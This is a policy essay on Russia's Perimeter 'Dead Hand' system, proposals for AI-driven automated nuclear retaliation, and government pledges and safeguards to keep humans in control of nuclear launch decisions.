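In the second half of the 1960s, a Soviet government commission recommended absorbing a nuclear attack and then retaliating with whatever survived. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union also considered launch on warning and rejected it. The chosen strategy works only if an order can still reach the missiles after warheads have hit Moscow.

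Perimeter is one of several backup channels for that order. RBC's *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, a Russian explainer, dates the decision to build it to 1974 and cites fear of enemy jamming as a main reason. Engineers replaced the warheads on an intercontinental missile with a powerful radio transmitter. This "command rocket" flies over the country and broadcasts the launch order to the missiles below. The United States kept Minuteman missiles with transmitters for a similar purpose until 1991.

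*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the newspaper article that brought the Perimeter system to public attention, reports that US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. According to RBC, the first was a command rocket from near Polotsk, in Belarus. It sent the launch order to a large missile at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985.

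Podvig reconstructs the launch procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents:

1. In peacetime the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order. To change this, the political and military leadership must send a "preliminary command", normally after the warning system has reported an attack.
2. The General Staff, the military high command, then waits for confirmation, which would usually be nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
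3. If the leaders are alive and in contact, they decide whether to launch, and they may decide not to.
4. If explosions have occurred and contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post has gone, a reserve command post may issue the order itself.
5. The order goes out through every channel that still works, including the command rockets.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* also describes a timer. If the lines to the General Staff still work and 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. If the lines are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

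That duty crew is the last human check, and nobody outside the Russian military knows how much freedom it has. It may have orders to launch once the conditions are met, or it may be free to judge whether launching still makes sense.

### What is automatic and what is not

Blair wrote that the Soviet invention allowed thousands of warheads to be "launched automatically" if the top commanders were dead or out of action. The Independent reported his claim that sensors would set off the command rockets without human help. Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems. According to *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), Yarynich later clarified that people in the protected command post still made the final decision.

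The confusion is understandable because the last step is automatic. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) explains that silo missiles receiving the signal would launch without their crews doing anything. The research organisation RAND also describes Dead Hand in a way that is easy to misread, as "an automated system" that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership. That description would be equally true if a colonel in a bunker gave the order.

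Soviet designers considered an early, more automated version in which the command rockets would launch by themselves unless somebody sent a stop order in time. They dropped it because they might not have been able to stop the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*.

The idea of an automatic response came up again in 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. The proposal was for leaders to switch the system to automatic during a "threatening period" and tell the enemy they had done so. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated in this way. The memorandum is good evidence for this, since Belyakov would have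 had no reason to complain about the neglect of something already in use.

### What is known about its present state

In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, an investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded, published evidence of a huge bunker project at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), which is based on Russian procurement records, reports that the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the bunker between 2018 and 2024, along with drilling machines and mining ventilation. The Insider reports about 20,000 tonnes of steel and at least 24 underground chambers.

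The records are strong evidence of the bunker's construction but weaker evidence of its function. To determine its function, the investigators relied on publications by Russian officers. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and later led work on a new part of it, wrote that the system could now work in "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, a person still gives the order, while in automatic mode, the sequence can run to launch once somebody has switched it on and its conditions are met.

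Podvig rejects the word "reactivated" because nobody had ever deactivated the system. He is probably right, since Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, saying in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Russia has also kept renewing the rockets. *Russian nuclear weapons 2023* (2023) lists nine launchers of a new type, Sirena-M, that carry a command module instead of warheads.

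Podvig also doubts that the automatic mode is new, and says the capability existed in the 1980s. This seems to conflict with his 2006 statement, quoted by The Insider, that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. He may have meant in 2006 that the rockets cannot initiate a launch themselves, and in 2026 that a command post could have passed on the order without an operator. Khalin was describing what the equipment can do. No public evidence shows that Russia has ever switched the automatic mode on, or who would have the authority to do so.

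### Why certain retaliation might deter

The American strategist Herman Kahn set out the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn did not recommend building it. He thought it would be frightening and persuasive, but that nobody could control it and a failure would kill far too many people.

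In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why giving up control can be an advantage. By the time anyone has to carry out a threat to retaliate, it has already failed to deter the attack, and killing millions of the enemy's people would not bring anybody back. An enemy who expects the survivors to see this may not believe the threat. The threat is more convincing if whoever makes it can no longer back down and the enemy knows this.

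Automation would extend deterrence to attacks on the leadership. If killing the president or the general secretary guaranteed retaliation instead of preventing it, an attacker would gain nothing by it.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that retaliation has to be certain. Let G be what an attacker gains if there is no retaliation, L the loss if there is, and r the chance of retaliation. Attacking looks better than peace only if

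(1 − r)G > rL, or r < G ÷ (G + L)

If an attacker would gain 10 from an unanswered strike and lose 990 if the other side retaliated, attacking is worthwhile only when r, the probability of retaliation, is below 1 per cent. If officers in a bunker would refuse to launch one time in five, r is still 80 per cent, so replacing them with a machine would add almost nothing to deterrence.

A crisis changes the numbers because the attacker may no longer expect peace. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of being struck first and losing 990. Waiting then has an expected loss of 495, and attacking looks better if r is below about 50 per cent. The officers' 80 per cent chance of retaliating still deters an attack. But if the attacker also thinks that striking first would cut the damage from retaliation to 200, attacking looks better even when retaliation is certain. Automation cannot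 help in that case, but having more weapons that would survive could, as could giving the other side less reason to fear an attack.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that the United States "may need to develop" an automated response system based on AI. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized this as giving AI "control over the launch button", which describes the idea fairly but omits their hesitation. Lowther and McGiffin also write that AI has failed many times and that choosing this option over others is not their main concern. Their argument has four premises.

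They first claim that warning time is shrinking. A RAND engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. They also cite stealthy cruise missiles and Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on an intercontinental missile.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that Avangard gives leaders more time because it is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance. This is right about the flight time, but ground radars detect a low-flying glider late, so the time between launch and impact may grow while the time left after radar confirmation shrinks. O'Brien accepts that submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but points out that this has been true for decades.

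The premise is therefore partly true, but it supports automation less than it seems to. A computer can decide faster than a president, but neither can react to a missile that no sensor has detected, such as a stealthy cruise missile.

Lowther and McGiffin's second claim is that leaders may be unable to respond because they are dead, out of contact or paralysed by confusing information. This is plausible, especially if the missile comes from a nearby submarine. However, the country might still be able to respond after impact even if the president could not respond before it. To preserve that ability, O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, spare communications and a presidential aircraft that can stay up longer by refuelling in flight. Russia has reserve command posts for the same purpose.

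Lowther and McGiffin also claim that an enemy may count on this paralysis. The enemy would have to be confident of silencing every command post and every person with authority to act, as well as destroying enough weapons. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, and none of the new Russian weapons that Lowther and McGiffin list can find them. The submarines address the loss of weapons but only partly address the loss of leaders, because their crews still need an order to launch.

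Delegation and sealed orders would close this gap, but delegation would give more people the power to start a nuclear war, and some of them might use it wrongly. A sealed order may be years old and may not suit the actual war. But an officer can notice that something is wrong with the evidence, or that the fighting has stopped, even if the instructions do not cover it.

The last premise, that automation is the best remedy, is the weakest. Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives:

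- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike more reliably, for instance by moving missiles around on roads and railways.
- It could watch for preparations and attack first.
- It could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they also have too little time and agree to arms control.

Lowther and McGiffin object that building more survivable forces would mean accepting an attack that kills many Americans and perhaps the leadership. But an automated response would not prevent those deaths either, because retaliation does not stop warheads that are already on their way. Waiting would mean losing some missiles in silos and suffering more damage to the command system, which is serious but much less than the loss they describe.

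Their proposal also goes well beyond Perimeter, as they say themselves. The president would approve responses in advance, and the AI would detect an attack, assess it and choose among those responses. To respond in the shrinking time available, it would have to do this before impact. This would be automated launch on warning, without waiting for nuclear explosions as the Soviet procedure did. Those explosions are the one piece of evidence that is very hard to mistake.

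Lowther and McGiffin recognize part of the difficulty, noting that the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned from repeated games, while nuclear war offers no such practice. O'Brien adds that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and early fighting might destroy the sensors and their data links. He admits that people would struggle with this too. His case would be stronger if he had compared their likely mistakes with a machine's, but those who want to remove the people surely bear the burden of proof.

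### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile once it has left its silo. A person who makes a mistake may discover it in the minutes before giving the order, as officers did in every known false alarm. An automatic system's mistake can be caught before launch only if its designers included a delay and somebody is watching.

The proposal has to reduce the total risk of war, not just the risk of a deliberate attack. Suppose automation halved the yearly chance of an attack on the leadership from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If a mistaken launch would be about as bad as a real attack, the system would be worthwhile only if it launched by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average. By the earlier rule for testing false-alarm rates, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch.

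Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could have shown that they had met this target.

Perimeter's launch conditions are not independent of each other. Its defenders can argue that several things would have to go wrong together, since neither a false alarm nor a broken cable causes a nuclear explosion. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could meet one condition and also cut off the leadership, which would meet another. Only the preliminary command would remain, and under the automatic plan of the 1980s, leaders would have given it at the start of a crisis. One bomb from a third party might therefore have been enough to trigger a launch.

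RAND describes three main routes to an accidental nuclear war involving Russia: a conventional war escalating, the warning system raising a false alarm, and Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack.

A rule could require many explosions in different places, which would make such an accident much less likely. But an enemy who learned of the rule would know how small an attack has to be to avoid a response. More generally, fixed conditions cannot allow for a war that nobody expected. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have let a single explosion pass without retaliating, presumably treating it as an accident. A machine that follows fixed conditions would not hold back in such a case unless somebody had thought of it beforehand. Supporters of commitment would answer, correctly, that this rigidity deters attacks by making the threat believable, but it also makes a mistake fatal.

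### A deterrent that nobody knew about

A doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists, which is the central joke of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. Peck notes in *Russia's "Dead Hand" Nuclear Doomsday Weapon is Back* that the Soviet Union still kept Perimeter secret from the Americans it was meant to deter. The automatic plan called for telling the enemy about it, which would have avoided this mistake.

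Telling the enemy might not have worked. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the United States was sceptical, and Podvig thinks it might have been just as sceptical of an explanation of the Soviet command system. A government would also struggle to prove that its automatic system was switched on, because its enemies would know that it could claim to have one without running the risks.

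Russia is now much less discreet about its retaliation system. LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* quotes a warning to President Trump from Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, about how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" can be. Such remarks may deter a little even if nobody knows exactly how the system works, since an attacker needs only to fear that retaliation is fairly likely. They work just as well if people in the bunker, rather than a machine, make the decision to launch.

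### Whether Perimeter made waiting easier

The best argument for Perimeter is that it may have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who believes that their own death or a broken telephone line will prevent retaliation has a strong reason to launch at the first warning. If a reserve command post can retaliate later, the leader can send the preliminary command, wait for explosions and do nothing more if none come. Podvig points out that the threshold for sending this command need not be very high, because it is not a launch order.

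This is a persuasive account of how the system was supposed to work, but no direct evidence shows that the system ever changed a leader's behaviour. The Soviet Union chose to wait out an attack well before Perimeter entered service, partly because its radars gave too little warning to do anything else. Perimeter has not led Russia to rule out launch on warning either. Russia's 2020 and 2024 doctrines allow nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles have been launched. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed.

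The benefit also doesn't depend on removing the duty crew. It is safe to wait because there is a protected command post, a way to send the order, and advance permission to use both. "Decide under attack", the American proposal for a delayed strike that the president can cancel, has much the same purpose.

Podvig argues that the duty crew matters less than people assume. If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, connecting the light directly to the key changes little. He worries more about automation earlier in the process, when the Russian system assesses a warning and leaders issue the preliminary command, or when American crews assess a warning.

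He is right that a person with no information and no choice is not much of a safeguard. But his own example shows that people with some of both can catch errors. The Soviet missile forces' command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake, in the 1970s according to Khodorkovsky. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Automatic equipment would have carried out the command in every division. However, the divisions might also have doubted a genuine command.

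### What better chips would change

Neuromorphic chips would make almost no difference to the argument for automated retaliation. They cannot slow a missile or keep a president alive and in contact, and the milliseconds they save are too few to matter. Perimeter's conditions (explosions, dead communication lines and a command sent in advance) are simple enough for early-1980s electronics to check.

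One modest benefit of lower power consumption might be that remote sensors that detect the flash, shock or radiation of a nuclear explosion could run longer on batteries after an attack cut the electricity supply. A reserve command post would then have better evidence, which would help a human crew at least as much as an automatic system.

Lowther and McGiffin's system would need far more computing because it would have to interpret an attack and choose a response. Faster chips would let it run larger models or combine more data before impact, but it would still lack recordings of a real nuclear attack to train on, and its designers would still have to show that its false-alarm rate was low enough.

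## What human control of nuclear weapons requires

A government can reject automated retaliation and still leave people little to decide. If software has filtered the sensor data, judged that an attack is under way and drawn up the options, the leader may only have to approve one. Whether this counts as human control depends on what the leader knows and what happens if the leader does nothing.

### A president with six minutes

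A human in the loop has to order a nuclear launch, while a human on the loop can only veto one. The difference matters most when nobody can reach the person in time, because the missiles will then launch unless the system requires a human order.

Suppose software falsely reports a missile attack and the president has six minutes to respond, the warning time that Lowther and McGiffin feared. No radar has detected any missiles, and the officers on the line have only the software's assessment. Suppose also that aides reach the president in time in four cases out of five, and that the president accepts the assessment nine times out of ten without independent evidence but only one time in 20 with it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much difference each change makes.

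| Chance of a mistaken launch | President must give the order | President can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| Software's assessment only | 72% | 92% |
| Independent evidence as well | 4% | 24% |

The 72 per cent is 0.8 × 0.9. If the president has only a veto, the 20 per cent of cases in which nobody reaches the president also end in a launch.

Putting the president in the loop cuts the risk by 20 percentage points in both rows, and independent evidence cuts it by 68. A president who has full legal authority but sees only a single screen would therefore still launch on most false alarms. In a real attack, requiring an order would mean that one time in five no order went out before impact, although submarines could still retaliate later.

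### What would make the control real

*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) warns of a wrong machine decision that operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge. Time and information are each of little use without the other. A president who had to decide within six minutes of the first detection of an intercontinental missile would do so before radar could pick it up. But even an hour would not help if no second instrument could provide data in that time.

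Falcone and colleagues give a fictional example of someone who lacks both. In 2028 a technical sergeant named Nichols watches for missiles at a base in Colorado. He used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw output, but new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. He has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. Nichols is in the loop in the ordinary sense, but he has no way to find a mistake.

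The person must also be able to refuse. No law obliges a president to launch, but Falcone and colleagues point out that having the option to launch on warning creates pressure to use it, because the president could face the consequences of indecision. Officers lower down need the same freedom. Messmer writes that Petrov was officially reprimanded for not following protocol, although he was right about the 1983 alarm. Crews who expect such treatment will tend to pass on doubtful warnings.

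Accountability after a nuclear war would do little good, so it has to cover decisions made beforehand. Someone should be accountable for the threshold at which software discards a track, for each software update, and for letting a crew work without the raw data. It would make little sense to blame a president for an error that nobody on the call could have found.

### What governments have promised

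The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Pranay Vaddi says the United States was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to make this commitment. The other four are Russia, China, Britain and France.

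Chris McGuire, who suggested a pledge of this kind in 2021 while at the White House, recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd. He thinks it got into the review partly because they had more pressing concerns.

Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment in the same year. The three governments also promised "human control and involvement" in a joint paper for the 2022 NPT review conference. These are all policy statements, which a later government can drop without its legislature's approval.

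No successor to the 2022 review seems to be public. The pledge survived the change of president, at least for a while. Hays quotes General Cotton repeating it almost word for word to the Senate in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office.

The US Congress put a related principle into law in December 2024, in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces. The section gives Congress's opinion that careful use of AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications. It also makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which include "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

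Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* claims that the NDAA section ensures human control over the final authorisation. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, reads it generously. The section protects the human steps that carry out a president's decision. It assumes that the president makes the decision, but it sets no standard for the evidence behind it. It also contains no penalty, test or duty to report.

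Later defence acts have dealt with military AI more broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes measures such as a computing roadmap and AI content in cybersecurity training. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed it by 219 votes to 206 in July 2026, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add firmer limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

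The best-known international commitment dates from November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no signed text, although people often call the commitment an agreement. Each government put the same sentence in its own summary of the meeting. Vaddi, who worked in the administration that negotiated it, says he "wouldn't call it an agreement". Scharre and Depp, in their interview with War on the Rocks, consider it a valuable first step. Both judgements seem fair, since China rarely says anything specific about nuclear policy.

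### A resolution that no nuclear power supported

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over" such systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind member states.

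According to the United Nations, nine states voted against the text. Six of them have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained. China did not vote against it, so it must have abstained.

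The American, British and French votes seem inconsistent with those countries' own pledges. One likely reason for the votes is the resolution's preamble, in which the UN General Assembly calls total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, a position that is hard to reconcile with a policy of deterrence. The votes are therefore poor evidence that these governments want machines to order launches, but they do show that the governments resist letting other countries write the rules. RSIS still sees the resolution as a useful platform for further talks. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* is more doubtful and points to rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

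### Talks in 2026

Before the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026, their officials discussed a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, which relays reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, describes Russia as more cautious than the other two because formal restrictions might reduce its freedom of action.

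The declaration of 19 November seems to contain no commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Croucher goes through it clause by clause in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) and quotes a promise of "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", with no date, venue or agenda. None of the clauses he quotes mentions AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

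The United States and China also agreed in 2026 to hold a separate dialogue on AI, but it does not seem to have produced a public commitment on nuclear weapons. Less official contacts went further in September, when American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that build on the Biden-Xi principle (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026). They worry, among other things, that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the two governments only minutes to work out who was responsible.

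The five NPT nuclear-weapon states are reportedly holding closed consultations on AI and strategic stability. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* attributes this claim to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, but the article was published by Pravda.Ru, a weak source. No joint text on AI appears to be public.

Russia's position is the least clear of the five. It voted against the UN resolution and seems to have made no public pledge like the American one. It also operates Perimeter, though people probably still give the final order in that system. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it easy to disavow fully automated launch but have yet to renounce it formally.

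### Most of the chain is outside the pledges

| Commitment | Parts of the decision it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decision | Policy |
| British and French statements, 2022 | Versions of the same | Policy |
| Biden-Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching summaries of a meeting |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Mainly execution and nuclear safeguards | Statement of policy in a US law |
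| UN resolution, 2025 | Command systems that use AI | Not binding |

A launch decision by a president with six minutes and one machine assessment would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement, because a human being makes it. It would probably also satisfy Section 1638, because crews would still turn the keys.

The 2022 review covers more because "informing" a decision could include assessment and advice. But no public document seems to list which actions count as critical or what the human must be able to do, so an officer who reads a filtered display aloud to the president could count as the human in the loop.

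Governments have left this gap partly on purpose. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because he expects AI to greatly improve detection and early warning. Messmer also thinks it could give leaders more time. A total ban would give up these benefits and might be impossible to define, because computers have calculated missile tracks since the 1960s. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams concludes that keeping a human in the loop is important but not sufficient. She asks what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that leaders can't do without it.

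This gap is more than theoretical because Strategic Command uses AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a July speech by Daryl Kimball, quotes the command's leader as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes the next step as turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

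### Reviews and records

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of how a country's nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that covers AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. She thinks both assumptions may fail for AI.

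The reviewers would have to follow information through the whole chain. They might give a crew a false track, see whether the software removes it, and find out whether anyone on the president's call could tell that software had been involved. The reviewers would need to understand both nuclear operations and AI, and Williams notes that few people do. The military would also have to let independent outsiders into some of its most secret parts. The findings would start to go out of date with the next software update.

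The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common framework for judging the hazards. It lists automation bias, invented outputs, software that attackers can exploit, and damage to a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Reviewers could then compare risks across systems and from year to year.

Audits depend on good records, which NORAD lacked for its equipment errors before June 1980. For every warning, a useful record would contain the raw sensor data, the software version, the tracks the software removed, the display each crew saw and the action each person took. The incident programme in the House bill could help if it covered nuclear systems. However, an enemy would learn a great deal from stolen records, and crews may hide their mistakes if they expect to be punished.

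### One channel without machine learning

Another safeguard is to keep at least one route from sensor to command post free of machine learning. A radar could use fixed, written rules to detect missiles and send the result to its own display. Messmer explains that rule-based systems give consistent decisions that others can replicate, while it can be hard to find out why a neural network reached its answer.

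Even a poor channel would be valuable if its errors were independent of the main sensor's. In the earlier example, only 9 per cent of the sensor's alarms on an ordinary day are real. The simple channel might detect just 90 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 100. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 90 per cent. If only the sensor reports one, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

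In a crisis so severe that the prior chance of attack is 1 in 100 a day, silence from the simple channel would still leave a 91 per cent chance that the attack was real. For its silence to be reassuring in such a crisis, the channel would have to detect attacks more reliably.

The old channel would cost money because it needs its own software, computers and trained staff. In this example, it would also produce three or four false alarms a year, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Older methods with hand-written rules can do badly in difficult scenes, as the research on infrared detection showed. There would also be constant pressure to improve the old channel by giving it the same software as the new one, which would destroy its value.

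Pravda.Ru mentions the related idea of physically separating launch systems from networks that run AI and passing intelligence to command centres only through one-way links. A one-way link would help to stop an intruder from working back through the network, but it would not stop a false assessment from reaching the command centre.

### Certifying software that changes

Certification means an authority approves a particular version of a system for a particular use. For a warning classifier, certification would have to cover the program, the trained weights and the training data. For a chip, it would have to cover the design, the factory and the supply chain, and engineers would probably have to switch off any learning on the chip.

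Freezing a system also makes its flaws slower to fix. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a network trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles that misclassifies a new North Korean one. Engineers could retrain it, but the new version would need fresh approval. A year-long approval would leave crews using software with a known weakness, while a week would be too short for the authority to test very much. No certificate could prove an extremely low false-alarm rate, because the testing would take decades or longer.

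Certification is therefore better at establishing narrow facts. Examiners can confirm that the chip always gives the same output for the same input, that the display shows discarded tracks, and that no command from the classifier can reach the launch equipment. Requiring these properties makes more sense than asking for a general finding that the AI is safe.

### Waiting for proof

The safeguards described so far improve the evidence a president has in those six minutes. Ending launch on warning would remove the need to make an irrevocable decision in that time.

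A simple comparison shows what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the warning is real. Let B be the benefit of launching at once if it is, which is mainly the use of missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. Let C be the cost of launching if the warning is false. Launching at once is better than waiting only if

pB > (1 − p)C

Let B be the value of saving the missiles and C the value of avoiding an accidental nuclear war. If the warning is 99 per cent certain, launching is justified only if B is more than a 99th of C. At 90 per cent, B has to be more than a ninth of C. If the only evidence is an alarm on an ordinary day, with a 9 per cent chance of being real, B has to be about ten times C.

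B is fairly small for the United States because its submarines could retaliate anyway. Falcone and colleagues also cite an analysis that found the country would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting.

Supporters of launch on warning can object that the posture is meant to deter an attack in the first place, and B does not include that benefit. This is a fair objection, but submarines provide much of the same deterrence without forcing leaders to decide before the missiles land. The objection is stronger for a country that has few submarines or cannot trust its communications to survive an attack.

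Falcone and colleagues point out that the cancellable order in their "decide under attack" proposal does not have to cover all forces. The president could prepare submarines and land-based missiles but keep bombers on the ground, avoiding one visible step that the other side might mistake for the start of an attack.

If a president waited out an attack instead of launching on warning, some missiles would be destroyed in their silos. The command system would need links that still work after nuclear explosions, both to send a launch order and to cancel it. The president would also have to resist advisers who wanted to launch while everything still worked. A government could remove the option of launching on warning by changing its plans and training, but another president could restore it.

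### Telling other countries first

Notifying other states of missile tests and space launches in advance is cheaper and addresses a different cause of false alarms. It gives their crews information that no sensor can supply. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recommends a notification agreement among the United States, Russia and China. Russia already has one with each of the other two, but the United States and China do not have one with each other.

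China has resisted new commitments of this kind, although it gave the United States and other countries notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. It argues that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals. It also suspended arms-control consultations with the United States that had begun in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The think tank suggests that Britain and France could help by joining, since they already give notice of launches voluntarily.

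The European Council on Foreign Relations also wants China to set up a centre like those that the United States and Russia keep open around the clock for urgent messages. On 11 September 2001, the United States used this channel to reassure Russia that US defensive measures were not aimed at it. A similar message might calm a rival that saw bombers start their engines during a false alarm.

Launch notices have to reach the radar operators, which did not happen in the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. A country planning an attack could also falsely announce a test, so crews should weigh any notice against the number and direction of the missiles they detect.

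### Whether one state can check another's software

Nuclear arms treaties have relied on things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as silos and bombers. Software has no physical form to count, and a government can copy or replace it in minutes. Even if Russia let American inspectors examine its early-warning software, they could not easily tell whether the same software would be running the next day.

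Cryptography could partly solve the problem of checking that a state still uses an approved program. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash. A state could give its rival the hash of the approved program and later show that the installed copy still matched, without revealing the program. But a match would not show that the program was safe. The rival would also have to trust the computer that calculated the hash, and the state might be running a second, secret system elsewhere.

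Chips are physical, so inspectors can look for them, but finding a neuromorphic processor in a command centre would reveal little because it might be removing noise from a radar signal. An ordinary processor can also run a small neural network, so the absence of neuromorphic chips would not prove that the centre used no AI. An inspector would need to know which network a chip runs and what its output controls. A military has good reason to keep both secret, because a rival who knew exactly how a warning classifier worked could more easily hide a real attack or fake one.

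Inspectors could check a few simpler things. They might confirm that launching a missile takes two people at separate controls, or that no data cable connects the analysis computers to the launch equipment. These inspections would be intrusive and would cover only sites the host declared. Perry World House notes that many testing standards are already partly public because of AI's commercial origins. Governments could agree to apply a public standard without showing each other their systems, but they would have to trust each other to apply it.

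Perry World House also thinks people exaggerate the problem of writing rules for such a fast-moving technology. Armed forces absorb new software much more slowly than companies release it, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for rules about who decides than for rules about particular models.

### Promises that only the careful keep

Sceptics argue that a pledge nobody can check will restrict only careful governments, because reckless ones will ignore it. This is a serious objection to uncheckable limits on warhead numbers, since a government that cheated could gain an advantage.

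Governments have little reason to secretly break a promise not to let a machine order a launch. Human officers are already likely enough to retaliate that almost any attack is deterred, so a rival that secretly automated its decision would gain very little. It would also bear much of the danger, since a mistaken launch would invite a nuclear reply. A careful government therefore loses little by keeping the promise, even if it suspects that others are cheating.

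Pledges can also influence the government that makes them. After 2022, a Pentagon official who objected to an automated design could point to a written policy, which McGuire's colleagues had found strange a year earlier. But a pledge does harm if officials treat it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

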